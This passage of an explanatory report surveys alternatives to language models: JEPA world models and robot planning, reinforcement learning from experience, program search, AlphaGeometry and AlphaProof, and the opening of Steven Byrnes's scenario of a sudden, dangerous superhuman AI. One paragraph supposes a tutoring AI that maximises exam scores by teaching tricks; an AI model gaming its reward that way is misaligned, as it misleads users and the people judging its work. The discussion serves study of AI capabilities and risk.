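The freedom to leave things out also allows the encoders to leave out everything. If both encoders gave (0, 0) for every clip, the predictor's loss would be zero, but the representation would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. This can't happen when training a language model because the text fixes the correct next token.

V-JEPA 2 uses two measures against collapse. Gradient descent never adjusts the second encoder, so training can't lower the loss directly by making the targets easier to predict. Instead, the second encoder's weights slowly follow those of the first:

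new weight = m × old weight + (1 − m) × first encoder's weight

If m is 0.99, each step moves the second encoder 1% of the way towards the first. This works well in practice. Collapse is still possible, because constant outputs would give a loss of zero, but training tends not to end up there.

Other remedies change the loss to penalize collapse. Contrastive methods push the representations of different examples apart. VICReg, which LeCun and two colleagues published in 2021, adds a penalty if any number in the representation varies too little between examples, and another if two of the numbers carry the same information. LeJEPA, a 2025 method by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, pushes the representations of many examples towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. Representations that have collapsed to a single point are far from this distribution and are heavily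 penalized, so the method doesn't need the slow-moving second encoder.

### Choosing actions with a world model

A model trained to fill in missing parts of a video has not learned to predict the effects of a robot's movements, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on recordings of a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand. The predictor takes the current representation and an action, and predicts the representation a quarter of a second later.

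To give the robot a task, the researchers show it a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph and the current camera image into representations. A planning program then looks for the action *a* with the lowest cost:

cost(*a*) = | predictor(current image, *a*) − encoder(goal photograph) |

The program starts with 800 random actions, uses the predictor to work out where each would lead, and keeps those that come closest to the goal. It then draws 800 more actions similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and plans again. Frequent replanning makes up for much of the inaccuracy. In one example, the best-scoring action moved in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have.

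This procedure requires no reward and no demonstrations of the task. A robot can use the same world model to pursue any goal that can be shown in a photograph, whereas a robot trained by imitation depends on having seen similar tasks.

### What V-JEPA 2 achieved

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder, which has up to a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video. The robot data came to less than 62 hours and included failed attempts. They then tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. They compared it with Octo, a small 2024 model that learns by imitation. Octo had already trained on more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the full collection from which V-JEPA 2-AC's robot data came.

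| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so small differences mean little. V-JEPA 2-AC also picked up and placed the box more often than it grasped it, which is odd because picking up the box requires grasping it. But its advantage over Octo is large on five of the seven tasks, and it was trained on far less robot data.

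A second comparison tests LeCun's main claim, that predicting representations is better than predicting images. Nvidia's Cosmos is a video generator with 7 billion weights, trained on 20 million hours of video. The researchers adapted it to the same robot data and used the same kind of planner. In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. The two tied at 20% on grasping the box.

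Much of this gap comes from speed. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it tried only a tenth as many candidates. That is 0.3 seconds per candidate against 0.002 seconds, a 150-fold difference. The result shows that generating images for every candidate is too slow for a planner that has to try thousands of them. It doesn't show that Cosmos models physics less accurately, because Cosmos had fewer chances to find a good action.

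The tasks were also easier than they sound. For picking up and placing, the researchers had already broken the task into steps by supplying three photographs: the object in the robot's grip, the object near its destination, and the object in place. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Longer plans are harder because errors build up with each prediction and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options per step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. LeCun hopes to solve this by planning at several levels, from broad aims down to single movements, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't do this.

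### Worlds made of pixels

Most of the systems that companies call world models generate images. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in, and it generates each new view in response to their actions. Developers hope to train agents in such worlds, where mistakes do no damage and nobody has to build the scenery.

Transformer reports that agents can use these worlds for only a few minutes and can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, says that both Genie 3 and its own Real-Time Frame Model produce "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when somebody tries to drive through it.

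The weakness follows from the training goal. A model trained to produce convincing frames doesn't need to store what is behind a closed door, because it can generate something plausible when the door opens. This hardly matters for a film, but an agent that left its keys behind the door needs them to be there when it returns. JEPA doesn't guarantee permanence either, because its training only rewards predictions over short clips, which lasted at most 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

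People can look at a generated world and see what is wrong with it, but a JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, so researchers have to test them indirectly, for instance with probes like the one in the Othello experiment. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 this way and found that its representations captured motion particularly well. On a test of recognising actions such as pushing or dropping something, it scored 77.3%, against 74.3% for its predecessor, V-JEPA, and 69.7% for the best of the other models they ran. It also set a record for predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later, though its accuracy fell for longer intervals.

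### Temporal-difference learning

A world model predicts what an action will lead to, but an agent also needs to know which outcomes are good. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent has to work this out from rewards, which may come long after the actions that earned them. A chess player may lose on move 60 because of a mistake on move 20.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, deals with the delay by updating one guess from a later guess. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of the total reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it changes its estimate for s:

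V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The part in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose position A in a game always leads to position B, and B always leads to a win worth 1. Both estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 1.

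| After game | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first game, the move from A to B brings no reward and B's value is still 0, so A stays at 0. The win then raises B to 0.5. In the second game, B has a higher value than A, so moving to B raises A to 0.25, half of B's value. Over many games, the effect of the win spreads back to earlier and earlier positions. The agent can then choose a good move by checking which next position has the highest value, without waiting for the game to end.

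Chess has far too many positions for a table, so modern systems use a neural network to estimate V and gradient descent to reduce the surprise. This creates a problem similar to JEPA's, because the network helps produce its own target. Developers use the same remedies: they block the gradient through the target and often compute the target with an older copy of the network.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore promising lines of play several moves deep. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone, so after each game, training adjusts the network towards the search's move choices and the game's actual result.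 The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

AlphaZero uses the final result of the game as its target instead of its estimate for the next position, so it doesn't use the pure temporal-difference rule. Still, it shows how far a system can get by learning from experience. After training on about 44 million chess games against itself and no human games, it beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, in a 1,000-game match, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

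AlphaZero was programmed with the rules of each game, so it could simulate any move perfectly and always determine who had won. MuZero, its 2019 successor, learned its own model of each game and used it to plan. Like a JEPA, this model doesn't predict every detail of what comes next. It predicts only what matters for choosing a move, such as the reward. MuZero therefore didn't need a perfect simulator, at least in games, but it still needed a clear score.

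### Does human data set a ceiling?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI has to return to learning from experience. They describe an era of simulation, when reinforcement learning agents mastered games, followed by an era of human data, when language models gained much broader abilities by imitating people. They think the field lost something in that change, because a system that imitates people can't discover knowledge for itself as AlphaZero could.

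Silver and Sutton give several reasons to expect a ceiling on what systems can learn from human data. The best data is running out, and new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from it. Human judgement also limits what a system can learn when people reward its outputs without testing them. If an expert rates a cake recipe only by reading it, the system will never learn that a strange-looking recipe tastes wonderful. The system can learn this if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward grounded, because it depends on what actually happened.

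They also apply the argument to reasoning. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these views by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI would have to do the same.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a program checking every step. AlphaProof is a strong example of the value of experience, but a weaker example of doing without human data, because it was built around a pretrained language model and started from human proofs.

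The argument for a ceiling is most convincing for systems that only imitate. Even these can sometimes outperform the people they learn from, by combining knowledge that no one person has or by avoiding individual people's mistakes. But a system can't learn whether a new drug works through imitation alone. That takes a trial, and the disagreement is about whether a language model can learn from the result as well as a system designed from the start to learn from experience.

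### Why automatically checked answers are a partial version

Language models already learn from some experience. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests. According to *Transformer*, much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use came from this method.

Reinforcement learning (RL) for language models differs from what Silver and Sutton want. Most of what the model knows still comes from human text, and RL mainly improves how it uses that knowledge. The model practices on separate tasks and stops learning when the company releases it. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously from a single stream of experience lasting months or years. They also expect such agents to find better ways of thinking than human language.

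The hardest difference to remove is the need for a clear answer, because in most important work nobody can score each attempt. Suppose an AI system runs a company for a year and profits rise by 5%. The rise may be due to a decision in March, a competitor's mistake or luck, and the system has made thousands of decisions but has only one result to learn from. Temporal-difference learning helps in principle, but long delays weaken the signal. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.00004 of its full value. Setting γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight but makes the estimates noisier.

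Choosing the reward is also difficult. Silver and Sutton suggest measures such as heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant, or exam results for a language tutor. But a tutor that maximised exam results might teach tricks for passing the exam. They propose using a second neural network to combine many such measures into one reward, and adjusting that network when users are dissatisfied. This reintroduces human judgement, although people would judge results instead of plans. Nobody has yet shown that it works on open-ended tasks over long periods.

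Some people who developed RL for language models share these doubts. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces.

### What the new companies have raised and shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The article quotes AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product within months. He also predicted that every company would soon call itself a world-model company to raise money.

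Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's AI fund among the investors. In September 2026 the company named six more co-founders, some of them from DeepMind, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*.

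| Company | Approach | Raised | Valuation | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | JEPA-style world models | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the investment | Preprints by LeCun and collaborators |
| World Labs | Generated worlds | $1 billion in 2026 | About $5 billion | Real-Time Frame Model; Atlas |
| Ineffable Intelligence | RL from experience | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | No product |

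World Labs has gone furthest in bringing a product to customers. It has released Atlas to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. AMI Labs said it would prioritise open-source code, but by September 2026 TechCrunch was using it as the main example of secrecy among world-model companies, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

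In late May 2026, preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). On 29 October, LeCun and Balestriero claimed that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026). If other researchers confirm the result, it would support LeCun's view that language models represent the world inefficiently, but it would not show that a small model could do what people use language models for. The emphasis on training data also fits the results of the New York taxi study.

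None of the three companies has shown a system that competes with a leading language model on general tasks. The companies are young, so this is weak evidence against their ideas. Their funding is also only weak evidence that the ideas will work, because a billion-dollar bet can be worthwhile for investors even if it has a small chance of success.

### What language models can take over

LeCun accepts that language models are useful and will get better at writing code. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports him as saying that these models won't reach human-level intelligence, because they predict likely words without knowing facts, have no lasting memory and aren't grounded in the physical world.

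The first objection is the weakest. Predicting text can force a model to represent what the text is about, as the Othello experiment showed, although the New York study showed that this representation may be incoherent. Leading models also train on images, so they no longer depend on words alone. The objection about memory is fair, but it also applies to V-JEPA 2, whose weights were frozen during the robot tests. AMI Labs says it wants to build systems with persistent memory, but predicting representations doesn't provide that by itself.

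That leaves grounding, which language models could gain by using parts of rival systems. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and got the best results of any model with about 8 billion weights on several tests of answering questions about videos, including 84.0 on PerceptionTest. The results were surprising because most researchers had thought such an encoder needed to learn from text as well as video. This is also a clear case of absorption, in which a JEPA processes the visual input for a language model.

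Large companies are working on both routes. Google DeepMind built Genie 3, and Meta hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's work on world simulation. In November 2026 DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The first Gemini Robotics models were extensions of the Gemini language model, so a company can put robots to work without first abandoning language models. The 96% isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2's scores, because sorting parts on a production line is more predictable than handling objects in an unfamiliar laboratory.

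World models also need a lot of data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's systems are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, the 2019 language model. GPT-3, which made language models widely useful, had more than 100 times as many weights and far more training text. A similar jump for world models would take much more video, and the scarcest kind records what a person did as well as what they saw.

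Increasing V-JEPA 2's training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1 percentage point. A model about three times the size added 1.5 points, and longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4 points, for a score of 88.2%. Removing about a quarter of the errors is real progress, but V-JEPA 2 still learns less efficiently than a child. A four-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience. V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained on nearly 60 times as many hours of video, and V-JEPA 2 still couldn't reliably pick up a box.

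JEPA may be most useful for reducing the need for recorded actions, the scarcest training data. Its encoder learned from ordinary video that anyone can download, and its action predictor needed less than 62 hours of existing robot recordings, none of them from the robots it later controlled. If harder tasks require a similarly small proportion of recorded actions, companies will have to collect far fewer than critics assume. So far the evidence is limited to a table-top robot arm.

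### Both routes remain within deep learning

V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are transformers trained by gradient descent, and AlphaZero's network also learned by gradient descent. If world models or learning from experience beat language models, predicting human text would lose its central role, but deep learning would remain. Silver and Sutton write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation.

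These systems would use the existing chips too. Ineffable Intelligence plans to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs in Google's data centres, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Forecasters could therefore still use growth in computing power as a reasonable guide to how fast such systems could grow.

It would be a worse guide to how fast they could learn. A company can run AlphaZero through millions of games in a day because chess is easy to simulate. An agent that learns from real drug trials or business decisions has to wait for the results, and more chips won't make a patient recover faster. Silver and Sutton mention that this could slow AI that improves itself. Running many copies at once would provide more experience but wouldn't shorten the wait for any one result. A sufficiently accurate world model would avoid the wait by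 letting the agent practise in simulation, so Silver's route to general intelligence may depend on someone succeeding with an approach like LeCun's.

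## Could symbolic reasoning and program search return?

World models and learning from experience would both still train systems by gradient descent. Symbolic methods instead compute with explicit rules and programs. Most AI researchers gave up on them decades ago as the main route to intelligence, but researchers now combine them with neural networks, most visibly in mathematics. Some think this combination supplies what language models lack.

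### What rules do well and badly

The main strength of symbolic systems is that their rules lead to exact conclusions. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, give an example of the kind of deduction involved. Suppose four angles satisfy

a − b = b − c

d − c = a − d

The first equation means that a + c = 2b, and the second that a + c = 2d, so b = d. Anyone can check each step separately, and the conclusion holds for all angles that satisfy the equations.

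A neural network offers no such guarantee. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, writes in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, because it estimates each answer from similar sums. He also writes that a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length, while a network that has learned to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten.

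Rule-based systems are hard to build because people have to write the rules. Chollet gives the example of recognising handwritten digits. A programmer might start with the rule that an 8 has two closed loops, then add an exception for a hastily written 8 with one loop open. He guesses that thousands of lines of such code might get 90% of digits right, which is much worse than a small neural network. The exceptions also interact, and thirty yes-or-no conditions can combine in about a billion ways, too many for anyone to check. This is why expert systems became so expensive to maintain.

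### Program search on a small puzzle

Program synthesis is meant to keep the exactness of rules without anyone having to write them. A computer searches possible programs until it finds one that produces the right output for every example input.

Here is a puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI, where R is a red square, B is a blue one and a dot is empty:

```
Input      Output
R . .      . . B
. R .      . . B
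R R .      . B B
```

Most people quickly see that the squares slide to the right and turn blue. Suppose the computer's language has only five operations: rotate the grid a quarter turn right, rotate it a quarter turn left, mirror it from left to right, drop every coloured square to the bottom of its column, and recolour red squares blue. It has no operation for sliding squares to the right, so the program has to turn the grid until its right side is at the bottom:

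rotate right → drop → rotate left → recolour

None of the 155 shorter programs works. Of the 625 programs with four steps, four work, and they differ only in when they recolour the squares. A computer can try all of these in well under a second. But harder puzzles need longer programs and more kinds of operations, such as counting shapes or finding the largest one.

| Steps | Programs with 5 operations | Programs with 100 operations |
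|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 100 million |
| 8 | 390,625 | 10 million billion |

At a million programs a second, it would take about 317 years to try every eight-step program in the larger language. If each step could work on any earlier grid, not just the latest one, there would be 40,320 times as many programs.

A neural network can make the search much shorter. After training on many solved puzzles, it takes a new puzzle's examples as input and gives each operation a probability. In this puzzle, the change of colour suggests recolouring, and the pile against one edge suggests dropping. If the network narrows 100 operations to five at each step, only 390,625 eight-step programs remain, and the search takes less than half a second.

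The risk is that the network leaves out an operation the solution needs. If its shortlist includes the right operation 90% of the time at each step, it will include all eight only 43% of the time. Developers can avoid this by having the search try unlikely operations later instead of excluding them, but then hard puzzles can again take a very long time.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues published in January 2024, applies the same idea to geometry. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from the given facts. If it doesn't reach the theorem, a small language model suggests something to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again. For example, if the theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the model might suggest adding the midpoint of the third side. The engine can then show that the two halves of the triangle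 match.

Choosing what to add is the hard part, because there is no limit to the points and lines one could draw. Few human proofs exist in a form a computer can use, so the engine also produced the training data. It worked out what followed from nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. This produced 100 million proofs. About 9 million of them used a point that the theorem didn't mention, and these served as examples of useful additions.

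The researchers tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4's suggestions | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for suggestions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine could solve almost half of the problems by itself, and the trained model's suggestions added 11 more. AlphaGeometry is a hybrid in the strict sense, because it would perform far worse without the engine. The neural part may have been less important than it appears from the table, though. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined the engine with an algebraic method from before the deep learning era, and reached the level of a silver medallist on the same problems without a neural network.

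AlphaGeometry can also attempt only problems that can be expressed in the language people have given it. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems of the past 25 years, up from 54% for the original system. The share of problems that the language could express rose from 66% to 88%. If the newly included problems were of average difficulty, the wider language accounts for about 18 of the 30 points gained, and the other 12 came from solving more of the problems it could express.

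### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience, handles other kinds of mathematics. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language with a built-in proof checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a search much like the one for the grid puzzle. A transformer with 3 billion weights reads the current state of the proof, suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. Lean carries out the suggestions, and the search continues from the most promising results. Training improved the suggestions so much that the final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search simulations, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more simulations.

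Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, Lean contributed mainly by rejecting wrong proofs. It did some routine algebra, but AlphaProof's network had to find the proofs. Lean's checks let AlphaProof learn from enormous numbers of attempts without learning from its own false proofs. A language model translated about 1 million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

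At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But experts had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, during which it trained on variations of the problem.

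### The same level in plain language

A year later, language models passed that score without a formal language. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six IMO problems in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO graders confirmed its score of 35 points. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that an experimental OpenAI model got the same score, though former medallists, rather than the IMO, graded its solutions.

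In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their AI models at a top maths contest. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved the same, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). An American investor reported perfect scores for four more models. However, only the two Chinese results were officially graded, and AI agents marked the other four, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

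The clearest evidence that a symbolic component is unnecessary at this level is a lower-scoring system that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They built it from openly available language models, with no formal prover, no other tools and no internet access. It scored 30 points at the 2026 contest, enough for a gold medal. The system still searches, since it writes many candidate proofs, criticises them and revises them, but networks do the criticising as well as the writing.

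A neural network checks proofs less reliably than Lean does. This hardly matters in a contest, where people mark the answers, but it matters a lot for a long proof of a new result. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Harmonic's Aristotle system translated them into Lean. This checked that the proofs were correct, but not that they were new. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for choosing IMO contestants.

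Luong and Lockhart say that DeepMind is still developing its formal systems and expects the best mathematical tools to combine them with language models. That seems likely, and symbolic checking would then be a valuable addition to a model that can already reason without it.

### Chollet's case for program search

Chollet thinks intelligence depends on two kinds of abstraction. One is grouping things by overall similarity, as when you recognise a beetle because it looks like others you have seen. The other is finding exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces them with one. He argues that deep learning is good at the first and almost incapable of the second, and that reasoning and planning depend on the second.

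His remedy would keep deep learning. Networks would handle perception and guide a search that assembles programs. When a piece of code proved useful in several tasks, the system would add it to a shared library. In the grid puzzle, the first three steps together slide the squares to the right. If the library stored them as a single operation, the solution would take two steps instead of four, and the number of candidate programs of that length would fall from 625 to 36. But a larger library also gives the search more options at each step, so it helps only if the network can identify the relevant pieces.

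In early 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, who had also started ARC Prize together, founded a company called Ndea to work on program search guided by deep learning. The best public evidence that this combination can work is results from other laboratories, especially DeepMind's in mathematics.

*Deep Learning with Python* mainly cites results on the first version of ARC-AGI as evidence that scaling isn't enough. From 2019 to 2025, the scale of language models grew roughly 50,000-fold, but the scores of those without extra reasoning rose only from 0% to about 10%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, however, scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% with much more computation. Chollet accepts that o3 showed real signs of adapting to new problems. He attributes this to searching or learning during the test, which he had said was missing.

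Chollet was right that something had to be added, but OpenAI added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning in words rather than a search through formal programs. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 also make it hard to argue that such models can't combine what they know in new ways. Chollet's remaining argument is that they are inefficient. The higher o3 score cost over $20,000 a puzzle, which he compares to cracking a code with a supercomputer. This is a fair criticism of o3, but it gets weaker every year as computation gets cheaper and models are better trained. For program search to return, it would need to stay much cheaper than language models or solve problems they can't solve however much is spent.

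### Concept graphs at Unreasonable Labs

Yuan Cao, who compared an LLM to a net with holes, wants to add a different kind of symbolic structure. He told Transformer that the human mind keeps updating a graph of concepts, and that people form new ideas by changing the graph itself. An LLM's weights are fixed after training, so he thinks it can only recombine what it has stored.

His company, Unreasonable Labs, said in March 2026 that it pairs language models with a graph of entities and the relationships between them. Scientists can inspect and edit this graph, and the system can test its ideas in physics simulations. Its other founder, Markus Buehler of MIT, told The Information that many discoveries come from carrying a theory from one field to another. His example was John Hopfield, who in 1982 applied an idea from the physics of materials to AI. In Hopfield's model, a neural network settles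 into a stored memory much as a magnetic material settles into a state of low energy. A graph could in principle reveal such a match, because the relationships are similar even though they connect different things.

The company's showcase, the butterfly-wing sheet mentioned earlier, is less convincing because an ordinary chatbot, Claude Opus 4.8, came up with something similar. A journalist at Transformer and her editor each tried the chatbot, and its printable design files looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

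This was an informal check, and nobody compared the strength of the two designs in a side-by-side test. But it shows that the example can't support the claim that LLMs need a concept graph to have such ideas. A better comparison would give the same language model the same problems with and without the graph, and have engineers build and measure the resulting designs without knowing which ones used the graph.

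Buehler also says that current models can only retrieve what people already know. That claim is too strong, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved some Erdős problems that had been open, although they were minor and could be solved with known methods. Inventing a new concept is harder, but it isn't clear that a graph would let a system do that either. If a language model fills in the graph from published papers, the graph's concepts come from people too. The company would have to show that its system can add a useful concept that isn't in those papers. It has raised $13.5 million, about an eightieth of what Ineffable Intelligence raised, so a lack of results so far is weak evidence against the idea.

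### Are language models that run code symbolic?

Leading language models now write programs, run them and correct them when they fail. Some people see this as the return of symbolic AI. A program is an explicit structure that the computer executes exactly, and a test can show whether the answer is right. A model that writes twenty programs and keeps the one that passes is doing program synthesis, with a network proposing the candidates. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this on a larger scale, using language models to rewrite programs and automatic tests to select the best. Gary Marcus has argued that such systems vindicate the neurosymbolic approach. They also resemble a suggestion by the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi, quoted in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, that a language model could produce an answer and a symbolic component could check whether it makes sense.

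Others would say that deep learning has absorbed symbolic methods. The model learned to program by gradient descent, from human code and reinforcement learning, rather than from hand-written rules, and it decides what code to write and when to run it. It uses the same Python interpreter as human programmers, and we don't usually say that part of a programmer's intelligence is in the interpreter.

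Both descriptions of the system are accurate, so it is more useful to ask how much the system would lose without its symbolic part. The mathematics results suggest it would keep most of its ability to reason. It could no longer test its code, which would be a serious loss for a software company, but its general competence would not collapse.

Some evidence also suggests that the software around a network can help a great deal, but that the network still limits what the system can do. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compared five models on the 2026 IMO problems, first in their own developers' coding programs and then in AutoFyn, a program that organises long tasks. AutoFyn raised one model, GLM 5.2, from 20.7 points to 32. But the models that the report classes as below the frontier did not solve the third problem in any of their 18 runs across both types of program, while Claude Fable 5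 solved every problem in both.

Symbolic tools matter more during training. Many of the automatic checks in reinforcement learning are ordinary programs, and developers would have a much harder time producing today's models without them. Deep learning has absorbed symbolic methods as a source of training signals rather than forming a lasting hybrid with them.

### What would show that the symbolic part is essential

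AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems with its symbolic engine, while GPT-4 alone solved none. This was evidence about the language models of the time, although it once looked like good evidence that mathematical reasoning needed a symbolic core. A more durable test would start with two systems that have the same network and training data and can both run Python. One would also have a built-in symbolic reasoner or concept graph, and the other would use the same amount of extra computation for further training and reasoning in words.

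The hybrid would have to outperform the neural network on many kinds of work, including tasks like planning a building project or diagnosing a faulty machine, for which nobody has written a complete set of rules. Its lead would also have to hold or grow as both systems got larger. If the lead shrank, the larger network would probably be learning to do what the symbolic part does.

Very long chains of reasoning are the most promising place to look for such a result, because small error rates add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a system has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake, unless it catches its errors. An exact reasoner doesn't have this problem if its starting facts are right. If language models kept failing beyond a certain length despite checking their own work, and hybrids did not, the case for a symbolic core would be strong.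 But mathematics, with its exact rules and perfect checkers, should suit symbolic methods better than almost any other field, and language models caught up there within eighteen months of AlphaGeometry's publication.

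## Could the brain or new hardware supply a different way to learn?

Symbolic systems lost their lead in mathematics to networks trained by gradient descent. The human brain is harder to dismiss as an alternative to deep learning, because it is generally intelligent and almost certainly doesn't learn by backpropagation. Steven Byrnes expects somebody to work out how it does learn, and he thinks AI that learns the same way will be much cheaper and much more dangerous than today's AI.

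### Byrnes's scenario

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario in which a small group discovers a new kind of AI that goes from obscure to superhuman within two years, using few people and few computers. "Foom" is older slang for such a sudden rise. Byrnes argues for only some of his premises.

| Premise | His estimate | Support he gives |
|---|---|---|
| A far better learning algorithm exists | No number | Argued from the human cortex |
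| LLMs will never reach superintelligence | "Not soon, not ever" | Stated |
| The successor needs little computation to train | About one gaming graphics card | Stated, with a pointer to earlier work |
| Little work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | Argued |
| Arrival date | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 | A few loose reasons |

Byrnes's argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million copies of much the same unit, each with roughly six layers of neurons. The copies start out random and learn from experience. There are dozens of theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that could see, talk and run a company, but the existing simulations are only toy models. He concludes that a powerful learning algorithm is still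 undiscovered. He thinks it must be fairly simple, because its instructions fit in the genome, and very general, because people whose brains evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming and rockets.

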